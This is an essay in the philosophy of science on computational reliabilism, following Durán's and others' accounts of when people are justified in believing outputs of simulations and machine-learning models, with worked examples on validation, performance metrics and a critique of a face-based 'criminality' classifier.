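# Computational reliabilism and accounts of reliability made for machine learning

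## Justified belief, reliable processes and opaque algorithms

Computational reliabilism is the position in the philosophy of science that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output when the algorithm is reliable. On this view, the grounds for calling an algorithm reliable lie outside it, in methods, expertise and scientific scrutiny. Juan M. Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, first developed the position for computer simulations, and Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) extends it to algorithms used across the sciences, including machine learning. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Emanuele Ratti and Lena Zuchowski, philosophers at the University of Bristol, propose an account for machine learning alone, modelled on how medical researchers turn a substance into a usable treatment.

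In 2020, a research team used BenevolentAI, a system that searches a large store of biomedical data, to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19. The search identified baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. One way to decide whether the team was entitled to believe that baricitinib was a medically sensible candidate is to retrace how the system arrived at it. For many algorithms in science, nobody can do this in full, so both accounts start from the question of what else, if anything, could entitle a researcher to believe the output.

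### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers treat this as a question about epistemic justification, the standing a belief has when someone has formed it properly with respect to truth. A lucky guess can be true and sincerely believed, yet hardly anyone would call it knowledge. The guess lacks justification, which most philosophers consider necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*.

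Suppose a woman read in a good atlas years ago that Canberra is the capital of Australia. She still believes it, but she has forgotten the atlas and cannot defend the belief if challenged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes traditional internalists as holding that a belief is justified only if the believer can produce reasons or evidence for it. By that standard her belief is unjustified, unless the bare sense of remembering counts as a reason. Externalists allow facts she cannot report to justify her belief. The atlas was accurate and her memory is good, so her belief has a sound connection to the truth whether or not she can show it.

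"Internal" and "external" have a second use in this debate, which is easily confused with the first. Durán calls a justification internal when it comes from the inner workings of the algorithm, and external when it comes from anywhere else. A researcher who defends an output by citing a published validation test relies on something external to the algorithm, but she can state her reason, which should satisfy an internalist about the believer. So a person could accept Durán's account of algorithms without taking the externalist side about the woman and the atlas.

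### Process reliabilism

Durán adapts process reliabilism, which the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman wanted to state the conditions for justification without terms like "evidence" or "good grounds", since those terms need explaining too. Older proposals for such conditions failed because of counterexamples. For instance, being unable to doubt a belief does not make it justified. During the Watergate affair, someone dazzled by the presidency may have been unable to doubt Nixon's word, however damaging the evidence became.

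Goldman thought such proposals fail because they ignore what causes the belief. Wishful thinking, hunches, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation yield beliefs that people regard as unjustified, and these processes are often wrong. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection are mostly right. He therefore proposed that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. On this view, justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from far off, because long-range glimpses mislead more often. Goldman did not require the process to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. He gave no exact threshold for reliability because he thought the ordinary idea of justification has none.

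Three details of the theory matter once computers enter.

- A process, for Goldman, is a general type that turns inputs into outputs. A single episode of looking happens once and gives one true or false belief; only a type can be right 80% of the time. (How broadly to draw the type is a well-known difficulty, the generality problem.)
- Reasoning and memory work on beliefs the person already has, and good reasoning from false premises can end in falsehood. Goldman therefore asked only that such processes be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of their outputs are true given true inputs, and added that the input beliefs must themselves be justified. Much the same holds of a sound program that someone runs on bad measurements.
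- Goldman counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, "though with some hesitation". An algorithm is plainly outside it.

Applying reliabilism to algorithms means changing it. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) reconstructs Paul Humphreys's version of the theory. In this version, the process is an algorithm running on a computer, and it produces an output that represents some fact accurately or inaccurately. The human belief comes afterwards, when somebody accepts the output.

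### Past success and propensity

Goldman spoke of a "tendency" to produce true beliefs and admitted that the word could mean either the actual long-run frequency of true results or a propensity, which also covers results that would occur in cases that never arise. He thought ordinary usage was vague on this point and left his theory equally vague.

William Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, found that view much too permissive. He thought reliability was clearly a disposition, like elasticity. A rubber band is elastic even if nobody ever stretches it. Likewise, an atlas can be reliable even if nobody opens it, and a thermometer can be reliable when it has just come off the assembly line.

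An invented example shows how much judging reliability by track record can differ from judging it by propensity. A clinic has a broken thermometer that always shows 37.0 °C, and its staff count a reading as correct if it is within half a degree of the patient's true temperature. They use it on 100 people, nearly all of them healthy, and 98 readings are correct. If half the patients had a fever of 38 °C or more, the thermometer would be right for about 98% of the healthy half and none of the others, which makes 49% overall. The clinic also has a new thermometer that would give a correct reading for 99 patients in 100, including those with fevers, but nobody has used it, so it has no success rate. Judged by track record, the broken thermometer is excellent and the new one cannot be rated, even though the new one is far better by propensity.

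Judgments of reliability depend on which cases the imagined run includes. Alston required that the cases be numerous, and varied enough to rule out other explanations of the success; a test of arithmetic should not contain only easy sums. He also saw that the circumstances need limits, because people could easily arrange surroundings in which good eyesight fails. A claim about propensity is therefore incomplete without a stated range of cases. On his view, counting successes over a suitable range is still the most direct way to find out how reliable something is, although the count is evidence of reliability and does not constitute it.

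Durán sides with Alston, against what Durán calls Goldman's "frequentist reliabilism". The label is too strong for the 1979 paper, in which Goldman names both readings and doesn't choose between them. Durán then sets the distinction aside as harmless for the chapter's purposes, which seems too quick for machine learning. A model's test results are a record of past successes, but a doctor using the model wants to know how it will do on patients who were not in the test.

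### Epistemic opacity

Reliabilism appeals to philosophers of computing because it does not require the believer to understand the process that produced the belief. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition of the obstacle to such understanding, epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time just in case the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether its result is justified. Opacity in this sense is common and can often be removed. Bookbinding, for example, is opaque to most people, but they could learn how it works by taking a course.

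Humphreys described a stronger kind of opacity in computational science. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to someone if it is impossible, given that person's nature, for them to know all the relevant elements. He held that no human can examine and justify every element of the computation behind a simulation's output, because the steps are too fast and too numerous. If a weather model divides the atmosphere into a million cells and updates each of them 10,000 times, it performs ten billion updates. A person who checked one every second, without sleeping, would need more than 300 years.

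Mathematicians can go through a proof step by step, even if they disagree about which steps are too trivial to bother with. When a proof is too long for one person, a group can divide it up. Humphreys thought computation is opaque for a different reason, since in practice even a group could not reproduce the computer's work.

Humphreys had already drawn a conclusion from this in his 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, in a passage that Durán quotes. He imagined slowing a computation down until a human could inspect each step, which would make the process transparent. The process is therefore opaque because it has to be fast, and scientists cannot avoid that need for speed. Hence, he wrote, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". He said that explaining what should replace it would need an extended work of its own.

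The argument is strong against anyone who demands to know every step of a computation. It is weaker against someone who wants to know only the important steps, as most defenders of transparency do. Humphreys also accepted that opacity can disappear. If mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that scientists now have to simulate, the relation between model and application would no longer be opaque. Opacity of this kind belongs to a particular method of getting an answer, and sometimes another method is available.

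### Three kinds of algorithm

What escapes the researcher differs a good deal from one sort of algorithm to another.

A computer simulation, in the narrow sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), is a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. Some simulations are based on equations. To simulate a severe storm, for example, modellers treat the air as a fluid, divide space and time into small pieces and compute how the values in each piece change. Others are based on rules for individual agents. In the economist Thomas Schelling's segregation model, agents of two colours occupy a chessboard, each with a preference about the colour of its neighbours, and even mild preferences lead to a fully segregated board. In both kinds of simulation, people wrote the equations or rules and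 can generally say what each one represents. The opaque part is the long chain of operations between the written model and the result. In agent-based models, the large-scale pattern is also hard to predict from the rules and typically appears only when somebody runs the program. Modellers also sometimes depart from theory, choosing equations that cancel out the errors caused by dividing up space and time.

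A symbolic AI system works with explicit statements and rules. BenevolentAI, as Durán describes it, is such a system. Its knowledge graph is a network of links that record relations between diseases, genes and drugs, and a search procedure follows the most promising links first. A researcher can display and read the part of the graph around one result. It shows that baricitinib inhibits AAK1, a protein involved in the virus's passage into cells, and also binds to GAK, a protein whose inhibition is thought to make some viruses less infectious. Several rival drugs lack some of these properties. The system is opaque mostly because of its scale, since no one can read the whole graph, check the source of every link or follow every branch that the search passed over. Some of the content is also retrieved automatically from research papers, and a link produced by an error at that stage may look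 just like any other.

Developers of a machine-learning model choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure fits those numbers to data, so nobody writes the rule that connects input to output. Ratti and Zuchowski use the example of a deep neural network that classifies magnetic resonance scans as cancerous or not. Such a network passes pixel values through many layers of simple units, and the parameters are weights that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce errors on the examples.

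Both the finished network and the optimisation that produced it are opaque. A detailed record of the weights throughout training would require an unmanageable amount of data, and the user does not know how each pixel or group of pixels affects the classification. Slowing the computation down, as Humphreys imagined, helps less than it would with a simulation. With enough time, a person could check every multiplication in the network and still not know why a particular pattern of pixels counts towards a classification of cancer. The pixels that matter may even lie outside the parts of the image that existing medical knowledge connects with the disease.

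### Measuring how well a model performs

People cannot simply read a trained model's rule off its weights, so they judge the model largely by its results. The training procedure fits the model's parameters to a set of examples called training data. Developers then measure performance on test data, which are further examples with known answers that were kept out of training. They keep the two sets separate because a model with enough parameters can in effect store its training examples, score perfectly on them and do badly on anything new, a failure called overfitting.

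Take 1,000 test scans, 50 of which show cancer, and suppose a model gives these (invented) results.

| | Model outputs "cancer" | Model outputs "no cancer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer present | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Cancer absent | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly: 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of actual cancers that it flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
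- Specificity is the share of cancer-free scans that it clears: 855 of 950, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of its cancer flags that are correct: 40 of 135, or about 30%.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. A program that outputs "no cancer" for every scan would be 95% accurate on this test, better than the model, but would miss every cancer. The four figures also don't measure how serious a particular mistake is, which is the basis for Humphreys's later worry about errors too rare to affect the success rate much but too serious to ignore.

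Developers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the score developers choose as the cutoff between the two labels. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built a neural network to sort over 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Durán infers from its AUC of 0.954 that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly, which does not follow. As a check against overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48%, roughly the level expected by chance. This suggests that the original labels corresponded to some real difference between the photographs, though that difference may have had nothing to do with crime.

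Precision also depends on how common the condition is. If the same scan classifier, still with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, is given 1,000 scans of which 500 show cancer, it flags 400 scans correctly and 50 wrongly. Its precision is now 89%, up from 30%. A hospital that sees only patients referred for suspected cancer could publish the higher figure in good faith, but a screening programme that relied on it would find that most of its alarms were false.

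## Computational reliabilism for computer simulations

Durán's reliabilism started from simulations whose results can't be checked against known answers, such as simulations of the climate in 2100 or of an epidemic that has not happened yet. Developers of a scan classifier, by contrast, can test it on a thousand scans with known answers. An early version of the view appears in Durán's doctoral thesis, *Explaining simulated phenomena* (2014), which mostly argues that simulations can explain things. Durán and Formanek first stated the view in full in *Grounds for Trust* (2018).

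They were answering Humphreys. As Durán recounts in *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019), Humphreys had also concluded from the rise of simulation that humans were no longer the final judges of scientific knowledge, and that a growing number of fields now had "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities".

### The argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A simulation is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense.
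2. So checking the steps cannot be what justifies anyone's belief in the results.
3. Scientists nevertheless rely on simulation results, often with good reason.
4. That reason must lie in the reliability of the process.
5. Nobody can establish this reliability by surveying the computation, so something outside the simulation has to credit it.

The first step rests on two human limits. A person may lack access to the steps of a computation, because the computer generates and discards them too fast. Even with a full record, she may be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in a finite time. Neither limit applies to a tiny program, such as one that prints "hello world". Someone who knows how the processor's circuits work can justify every step of it, so it is not opaque to her. Durán and Formanek use "impossible" in a common-sense way, to mean impossible for people with limited time,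 space and mental capacity.

A sceptic would dispute the third step, and Durán and Formanek give little independent support for it. They point out that without trust in the results there would be little reason to run simulations, and that debates about whether simulations resemble experiments would lose their point. A sceptic could accept both consequences. The argument supports only the conditional claim that if a simulation is reliable, people are justified in believing its results. Someone still has to find out, case by case, whether a simulation is reliable.

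The fourth step works by elimination, so it depends on ruling out the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that the philosophers Barberousse and Vorms, and later Claus Beisbart, have defended. On this view, people may trust their senses and other people's testimony without first collecting evidence that these are trustworthy, and perhaps they may trust simulations in the same way. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado reply that a complex simulation is a poor candidate for such trust because it often combines parts that nobody has tested together. If they are right, the elimination looks stronger, but it is also harder to show that any particular simulation is reliable.

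Computational reliabilism holds that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computer simulation. The belief can be specific, such as that the Arctic will warm as theory predicts, or general, such as that the simulation's results are accurate enough for their intended use.

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object that a belief based on a computer's output never results from the computer alone. A rescue robot's screen might label an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious, so the same output can produce a belief through a reliable process in one person and an unreliable process in another. They also note that computational reliabilism sets no threshold for how often a process must be right. Goldman didn't set one either, but an engineer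 deciding whether to use a simulation needs some figure.

### Reasons for trusting the sources

Goldman's theory requires nothing more, since no one has to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this ignores much of what scientists do, such as testing their programs and arguing about whether the tests are any good. They therefore add the JJ principle, under which a method yields justified beliefs only if the method is itself justified. They apply it to the methods used to judge the simulation reliable, but not to the simulation itself. A researcher who relies on a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for thinking that it works.

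Durán and Formanek use the example of Schelling's segregation model, in which a pseudo-random number generator sets the agents' starting positions. If the generator is faulty and clusters the colours from the start, the segregation at the end may have little to do with the agents' preferences. Trust in the result thus depends on trust in the generator, which depends on trust in the tests the generator passed, and so on. They call this a "retrospective reliability chain" and write in a footnote that they cannot say where it ends.

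It is also unclear what the second requirement is needed for. Suppose two laboratories run the same reliable storm model. One has the verification reports and the comparisons with past storms, while the other downloaded the program and knows nothing about it. Both laboratories are justified under the compact formula, but only the first seems to be justified under the JJ principle. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism is a hybrid that requires both a process that is in fact reliable and a person who can give reasons for thinking so. They read it as guidance for people who must decide whether to trust a system. That seems the best reading, but it gives up part of the externalism that made reliabilism attractive.

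### Verification and validation

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation, which engineers treat as separate activities. Verification means checking whether the program correctly solves the mathematical model, and validation means checking whether the model represents the real system well enough for the intended purpose.

For example, suppose a cup of coffee starts at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C, and its cooling rate in the model, in degrees per minute, is 0.1 times its excess over room temperature. This equation has an exact solution. After t minutes the temperature is 20 + 60e^(−0.1t), which gives 42.1 °C after ten minutes. A simulation instead moves forward in steps and treats the cooling rate as constant within each step.

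| Length of step | Simulated temperature after 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35.0 °C |
| 1 minute | 40.9 °C |
| 0.1 minutes | 42.0 °C |
| Exact solution | 42.1 °C |

The results converge as the steps get shorter. Cutting the step from one minute to a tenth of a minute cuts the error to about a tenth, the rate mathematicians expect of this method. Checking for such convergence is an important part of solution verification, which Durán and Formanek call calculation verification. Solution verification also covers human mistakes in preparing the input and analysing the output. Code verification looks for faults in the program itself, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus, and for problems with the compiler, the software libraries or the hardware.

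Results can converge even when the program contains a mistake. If the programmer had typed 0.2 for the cooling rate, they would converge just as well on the wrong number. Comparing them with the exact solution would reveal the mistake, but scientists often run simulations because they have no exact solution.

None of this shows that real coffee behaves like the model. If a thermometer in the cup reads 38 °C after ten minutes, verification has succeeded and validation has failed, perhaps because the model leaves out evaporation. Durán and Formanek describe validation using a list from the engineers William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano. Modellers measure how far the results are from experimental data, extend the comparison to the conditions in which they mean to use the model, and decide whether it is accurate enough. The extension is the risky part, because a model validated in a still room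 may do badly in the wind. A simulation might also match the data even if the hypothesis were false, and the philosopher Wendy Parker, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, wants modellers to ask whether it would have.

Eric Winsberg, another philosopher of simulation, doubts that the two activities can be separated so cleanly. Suppose the real coffee does reach 42.1 °C, and a modeller limited to one-minute steps lowers the cooling rate to 0.0952 to compensate for the coarse steps. The simulation now also gives 42.1 °C. But the exact solution of the altered equation is 43.2 °C, so the simulation gives the right temperature only because the error in solving the equation offsets the change to the cooling rate. Modellers make such adjustments deliberately in serious work, and when they do, they can only test the equation and the method together.

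### Robustness analysis

Scientists also compare different models of the same thing. In robustness analysis, as the philosopher Michael Weisberg describes it, researchers first check whether a varied group of models all predict a common result. They then look for the structure that the models share and that produces the result. The outcome is a conditional statement: other things being equal, whenever this structure is present, this result follows. Varying a few parameters or starting values isn't enough on Weisberg's account, because the models have to differ in structure. (In machine learning "robustness" usually means something else, that a model's outputs hold up when its inputs change.)

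Durán and Formanek's example is a 2010 comparison of two epidemic simulations by Marco Ajelli and colleagues. One simulated individual people in Italy, with a detailed network of contacts based on population data. The other, called GLEaM, divided the population into cells, assigned each cell to its nearest airport, and moved people between the resulting subpopulations. The epidemic peaked at close to the same time in both simulations. The share of the population infected was larger in GLEaM, by 5–10%, because it left out most of the detail about who meets whom.

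This kind of comparison can reveal results that come from one model's simplifications. The two models represented human contact very differently but gave similar peak dates, so the peak date probably does not depend on either representation. But the comparison cannot reveal an error that the models share. Ajelli's team gave both simulations the same initial and boundary conditions. If those conditions had included too few infected people at the start, both epidemics would have peaked too late, and the models would have agreed just as closely.

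Durán and Formanek conclude that there are good reasons to believe that the core structures of the two models correspond very well to the actual timing of the epidemic. This conclusion is too strong, because Weisberg's conditional is about what happens if the structure is present. Two simulations cannot establish that it is present in Italy, though dated records of real cases could. Durán and Formanek also hold that cheap computing makes robustness analysis easier by letting researchers produce many models, but adding models helps little if they all share a wrong assumption.

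### A history of successes and failures

The third source is the track record of the techniques used to build simulations. These techniques are reused across simulations, and Winsberg has argued that their past successes give some independent support to new models built with them.

The example is a team designing a simulation that involves a network. The 2018 paper mentions ring and star layouts, and Durán later adds tree and mesh. In a ring, each node links to two neighbours. In a star, every node links to a single hub. A tree branches out from a root, and in a full mesh every node links to every other. With twenty nodes, a ring needs 20 links and a message may have to make ten hops. A star needs only 19 links and never more than two hops, but it stops working if the hub fails. A full mesh delivers every message in one hop and easily survives a broken link, but it needs 190 links. There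 is no standard method for choosing the best layout. Designers build prototypes, measure them against the project's requirements and draw on earlier projects. Their result then joins the record that the next team consults.

The record should include failures too. Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were often cryptic, and the machine had no backup safety mechanism. A competent programmer who knows the case will try to avoid all three faults.

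The network example supports less than it might seem to, because the prototypes compete on things like speed and cost, and a fast network can still deliver false results. A layout's good record is evidence that the output is true only where a bad layout would corrupt the output, for instance by losing messages.

A good record can also mislead when the setting changes, as Durán and Formanek acknowledge. Durán later discussed a famous instance, the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance software reused modules that had worked well on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity that exceeded 32,767, the largest value the format could hold. The error caused the rocket to veer off course and begin to break up, and it self-destructed.

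### Expert knowledge

For the fourth source, Durán and Formanek follow the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who treat expertise as something real that people acquire by joining a group of experts and learning its practices. Durán and Formanek relax the idea of membership. A physicist who knows the theory thoroughly but doesn't know how the program implements it counts as an expert on the simulation, and so does a programmer who knows little of the theory.

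Experts choose the theory and the assumptions, and they have a sense of the range in which results should fall, so they can spot output that makes no sense. The other three sources also depend on their judgment. In robustness analysis, for example, they sometimes have to judge whether two models share a structure. Ajelli's team had reason to expect the two epidemics to differ in size by 5–10%, so a gap of that size did not alarm them. The danger is that the same people choose the assumptions and then judge the output by whether it looks as they expected. They could build a mistaken belief into the model and then accept the output because it fits that belief, or they might reject a correct result because it surprised them.

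Durán and Formanek consider expertise a rather weak source by itself because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger because these depend on mathematics, but they offer no way to measure the strength of any source. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, concede that the account does not specify how the four sources fit together or for what range of cases a model is reliable. They leave those details to applications. Durán has since reorganised the sources into three types of indicator, but how to weigh them remains an open question.

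### Validation without observations

Scientists often use simulations where data are sparse, so the simulations that most need validation are often the hardest to validate. Scientists can sometimes test parts of a model. For example, climate modellers can't yet observe the clouds of 2100, but they can compare a model's cloud component with present-day clouds. These tests help, but components that perform well separately may still give wrong results when combined.

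Durán and Formanek suggest that researchers can validate simulations by checking them against each other, as Ajelli's team did, and not only against empirical data. But this is robustness analysis, so counting it as both validation and robustness would count the same evidence twice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, for simulated societies that have no real counterpart, the philosopher of computing Giuseppe Primiero would define validation as comparison with an intended system. This makes sense for an artificial society, but success would show only that the modellers had built what they meant to build.

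Durán and Formanek discuss climate science as a hard case. They hold that expert knowledge matters more there than validation because data are scarce, and they deny that this means accepting weaker standards of verification and validation. But they rank expert knowledge below validation, so belief in climate projections would rest largely on a weaker source. They may underestimate the field, since climate modellers can compare their models with past observations. Those results must still be extended to a warmer world that nobody has observed, which is again risky.

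### Whether verification is external

The fifth step of the argument requires "procedures external to the simulation itself". Validation fits because it compares output with the world. A convergence test also fits, since anyone can run a program with shorter and shorter steps without reading its code. Code verification does not obviously fit, because it often involves examining the program. For example, according to Durán, formal verification of the reused Ariane module would have found the fault, but formal verification involves analysing the module.

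The best defence is to distinguish the program from the run. The coffee simulation needs one line of code for its cooling rule, and with steps of a tenth of a minute the computer applies that line a hundred times. A person can check the line once without checking each application. Humphreys declared it impossible to survey the run, so code verification can be internal to the program and still answer him. This defence doesn't support the broader claim, which Alvarado has attacked, that people can establish reliability without looking inside an algorithm at all.

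Symons and Jack Horner argue that nobody can test all the paths through typical scientific software. Each choice between two branches can double the number of possible paths, so 27 such choices in a row allow over 134 million. They also argue that the usual statistics of sampling cannot solve this problem, because success on the tested paths is a poor guide to errors on the others. Durán and Formanek cite Symons and Horner as allies because they still think people can trust software, but their argument also counts against relying on software tests as a source of reliability.

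### Newman on software engineering

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that large programs are opaque when their developers have neglected sound engineering. He thinks nobody needs to check every path if the software is well built. Good developers divide a program into modules with clean boundaries, so that people can find a fault and correct it in one place. On this view, opacity is a defect of particular programs and no reason to treat computers as superior authorities.

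Newman criticizes Winsberg and Johannes Lenhard, who argued that when a climate model fails to match the data, nobody can trace the failure to a particular part. Its modules interact constantly, it contains "kludges" (clumsy patches that few people understand), and it inherits features from older models that are hard to change. Newman accepts this description but thinks better practice could prevent much of the problem. *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015) cites a study of a large commercial system over 17 years and six releases. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to survive into the next release. About 80% of these defects were concentrated in 20% of the components. Newman also rejects Winsberg's idea that a technique's history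 is a reason to trust it. He thinks a kludge that has survived for years keeps causing errors and maintenance work.

The evidence that bad architecture does harm is good, although it comes from one commercial product and not from a simulation. It does not show that anyone can survey a run. Newman has in effect replaced Humphreys's standard of knowing every relevant step with the easier standard of being able to find and fix mistakes. The easier standard seems more sensible for most scientific purposes.

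Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity. Modular design hides the details of one level from people working at another, so a programmer can use a module without knowing how the machine carries it out. This is true, but a module that someone can inspect when something goes wrong is much less troubling than code that nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek already include software quality engineering in verification, so the two sides differ mainly over how much it matters.

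Good program design is not enough to make a simulation reliable, since a well-organised program can solve the wrong equations. Newman agrees that simulations also need calibration against well-attested data. Unless modellers understand why a simulation departs from past observations, he writes, its predictions "have no better standing than mere speculation". Durán has since added that the relevant expertise extends well beyond software engineers, to people such as physicians and chemists who may never read the code, and that programmers never document every line. The first point is fair, but Newman could answer the second by saying that undocumented code is the kind of technical debt he criticises.

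## Computational reliabilism extended to machine learning and symbolic AI

Checking a simulation partly means checking that the program solves the right equations. Developers of a neural network can check that the training procedure runs as intended, but they have no written rule for, say, recognising cancer to compare the trained weights against. The four sources of reliability from 2018 therefore only partly carry over to machine learning. In the 2026 chapter, Durán adds further sources that have more to do with scientific knowledge and with the people who scrutinise results.

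### What makes an output justified

On Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. This requires people to have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the system according to a range of reliability indicators, which are methods, metrics, practices and bodies of knowledge that count towards reliability.

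Durán changed "algorithm" in the preprint of the chapter to the broader "algorithmic system" in the published definition. As Durán explains in the 2025 defence of reliabilism, the process that must be reliable includes the social and technical setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm. For example, if hospital staff regularly give a good scan classifier the wrong kind of image, the system as a whole may be unreliable.

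Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, Durán takes "true" to mean adequate for the purpose at hand. For instance, an estimate of a tumour's width that is off by 4 mm may be good enough for deciding whom to scan again but useless to a surgeon planning where to cut. This definition suits science, which makes much use of idealised models. It also means that nobody can call a system reliable without first stating what it is for.

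Durán only later came to prefer propensity over track record. An earlier unpublished draft, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, called computational reliabilism frequentist and held that persistent failures would change the relative frequency of good outputs. The published chapter has nearly the same sentence with "propensity" in place of "frequency", which isn't quite right. When a model fails repeatedly on new patients, people should lower their estimate of its propensity to produce good outputs. The propensity itself changes only if the model or its surroundings change, and it may have been low since release.

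### Three types of indicator

Durán sorts the indicators into three types and calls each individual instance a token.

| Type | What it concerns | Some tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance of algorithms | How well the algorithm computes, and how few errors it makes | Validation, benchmarking, protocols for collecting and curating data, use of data unlike the training data, choice of architecture, the record of past implementations |
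| Computer-based scientific practice | How well people have built scientific concepts, models and theories into the algorithm | Expert knowledge, knowledge-based integration |
| Social construction of reliability | Whether scientific and other communities accept the algorithm and its outputs | Debates about replication, checks against established results, clinical trials, assessments in which citizens and policymakers take part |

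Most of the 2018 sources now fall under technical performance, while expert knowledge has moved to the second type. Validation works for machine learning much as it does for simulation. If an algorithm predicts how a patient's disease will progress, researchers can compare the prediction with records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Durán adds that no validation technique suits every algorithm, so people have to agree beforehand that the one they use fits the data and the task.

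Expert knowledge includes the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as the number of layers in a network. Durán cites an experiment by the computer scientists Jan van Rijn and Frank Hutter in which the final performance of deep learning models varied with how researchers chose these settings. A skilled choice improves the model, but Durán also warns that people can manufacture high accuracy this way. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a model, each right 80% of the time in the long run, and tests them all on the same 400 cases. Chance alone moves each score by about two percentage points in either direction. If the versions err independently, the best will probably score around 85%. If the team reports only that figure, it overstates the model's accuracy without inventing any data.

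Experts also decide what the algorithm's categories mean. Developers can easily code "healthy" as having bodily measurements within the normal statistical range, but some communities regard blood transfusion as harmful and would count anyone who has had one as unhealthy. The program applies whichever definition developers code to everyone in the database, and someone with knowledge of medicine or of the patients has to recognize that other definitions are possible.

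Knowledge-based integration is the connection between an algorithm and the established theories, evidence and concepts of its field. The two worked cases below differ most on this indicator.

Durán compares the indicators to the grounds for trusting a microscope. Its makers apply the laws of optics, its user knows what to look for, and a scientific community can judge what the user reports. Well-ground lenses make the microscope more accurate, whereas the community's approval gives other people a reason to trust the image without changing it. Durán declines to settle whether indicators have a reliability-conferring property or are only a means of conferring reliability.

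This distinction matters when scientists approve a bad algorithm. If approval is evidence of reliability, they have simply made a mistake. If approval helps to make an algorithm reliable, the bad algorithm was to some degree reliable until they changed their minds. The phrase "social construction of reliability" suggests the second reading, but only the first fits the idea that reliability is a propensity. Scrutiny can still improve a system when it leads developers to change it.

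### The face classifier

Durán's main unfavourable case is the network that sorts identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) contains a reply to critics and the original paper, which gives the details.

Wu and Zhang used 1,856 photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair or scars. For the non-criminal class, they used 1,126 pictures that a program had collected from the internet. The other 730 came from the police, and 330 of those showed wanted suspects, so nearly half of the "criminal" labels may have rested on suspicion and not on a conviction. Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures to the face, converted them to greyscale and evened out the tones. They then divided the photographs into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotating until every part had served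 as the test set.

The neural network did best of the four kinds of classifier they tried, with an accuracy of 89.51% and an AUC of 0.954. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the two classes. Durán mistakes it for the share of faces sorted correctly, but a classifier can rank the classes perfectly and still label many faces wrongly. Suppose three non-criminals score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, three criminals score 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45, and the cutoff is 0.5. Every criminal outscores every non-criminal, so the AUC is 1, but the classifier labels all six "non-criminal" and its accuracy is 50%. The network's accuracy of 89.51% means about 195 mistakes in 1,856 photographs, more than twice as many as Durán's reading implies. A program that labelled everyone "non-criminal" would have been right 61% of the time.

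Durán also reports that Wu and Zhang retrained every layer while modifying the network's architecture, and treats the unchanged accuracy as a further point in the algorithm's favour. According to the original, they retrained an existing network called AlexNet while keeping its architecture. This was simply how they built the classifier, and it was no extra test. (Durán's unpublished draft has this detail right.)

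Retraining the network on random labels was a real test, and it brought accuracy down to 48%. Wu and Zhang concluded that only an intrinsic difference between the two groups of faces could explain the earlier success. But random labels break the link between the label and everything else about a photograph, including its source. The test would have come out the same way if the network had learned to tell police photographs from website photographs.

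They also tried to rule this out by adding enough visual noise to mask any trace left by particular cameras. The network's accuracy fell to about 77%, still well above chance, but such noise leaves many other differences in place. In their reply they acknowledged that the criminals' pictures were government identity photographs, while organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken most of the others for their websites. They had not been able to control for social and economic status, and expected accuracy to drop if they did.

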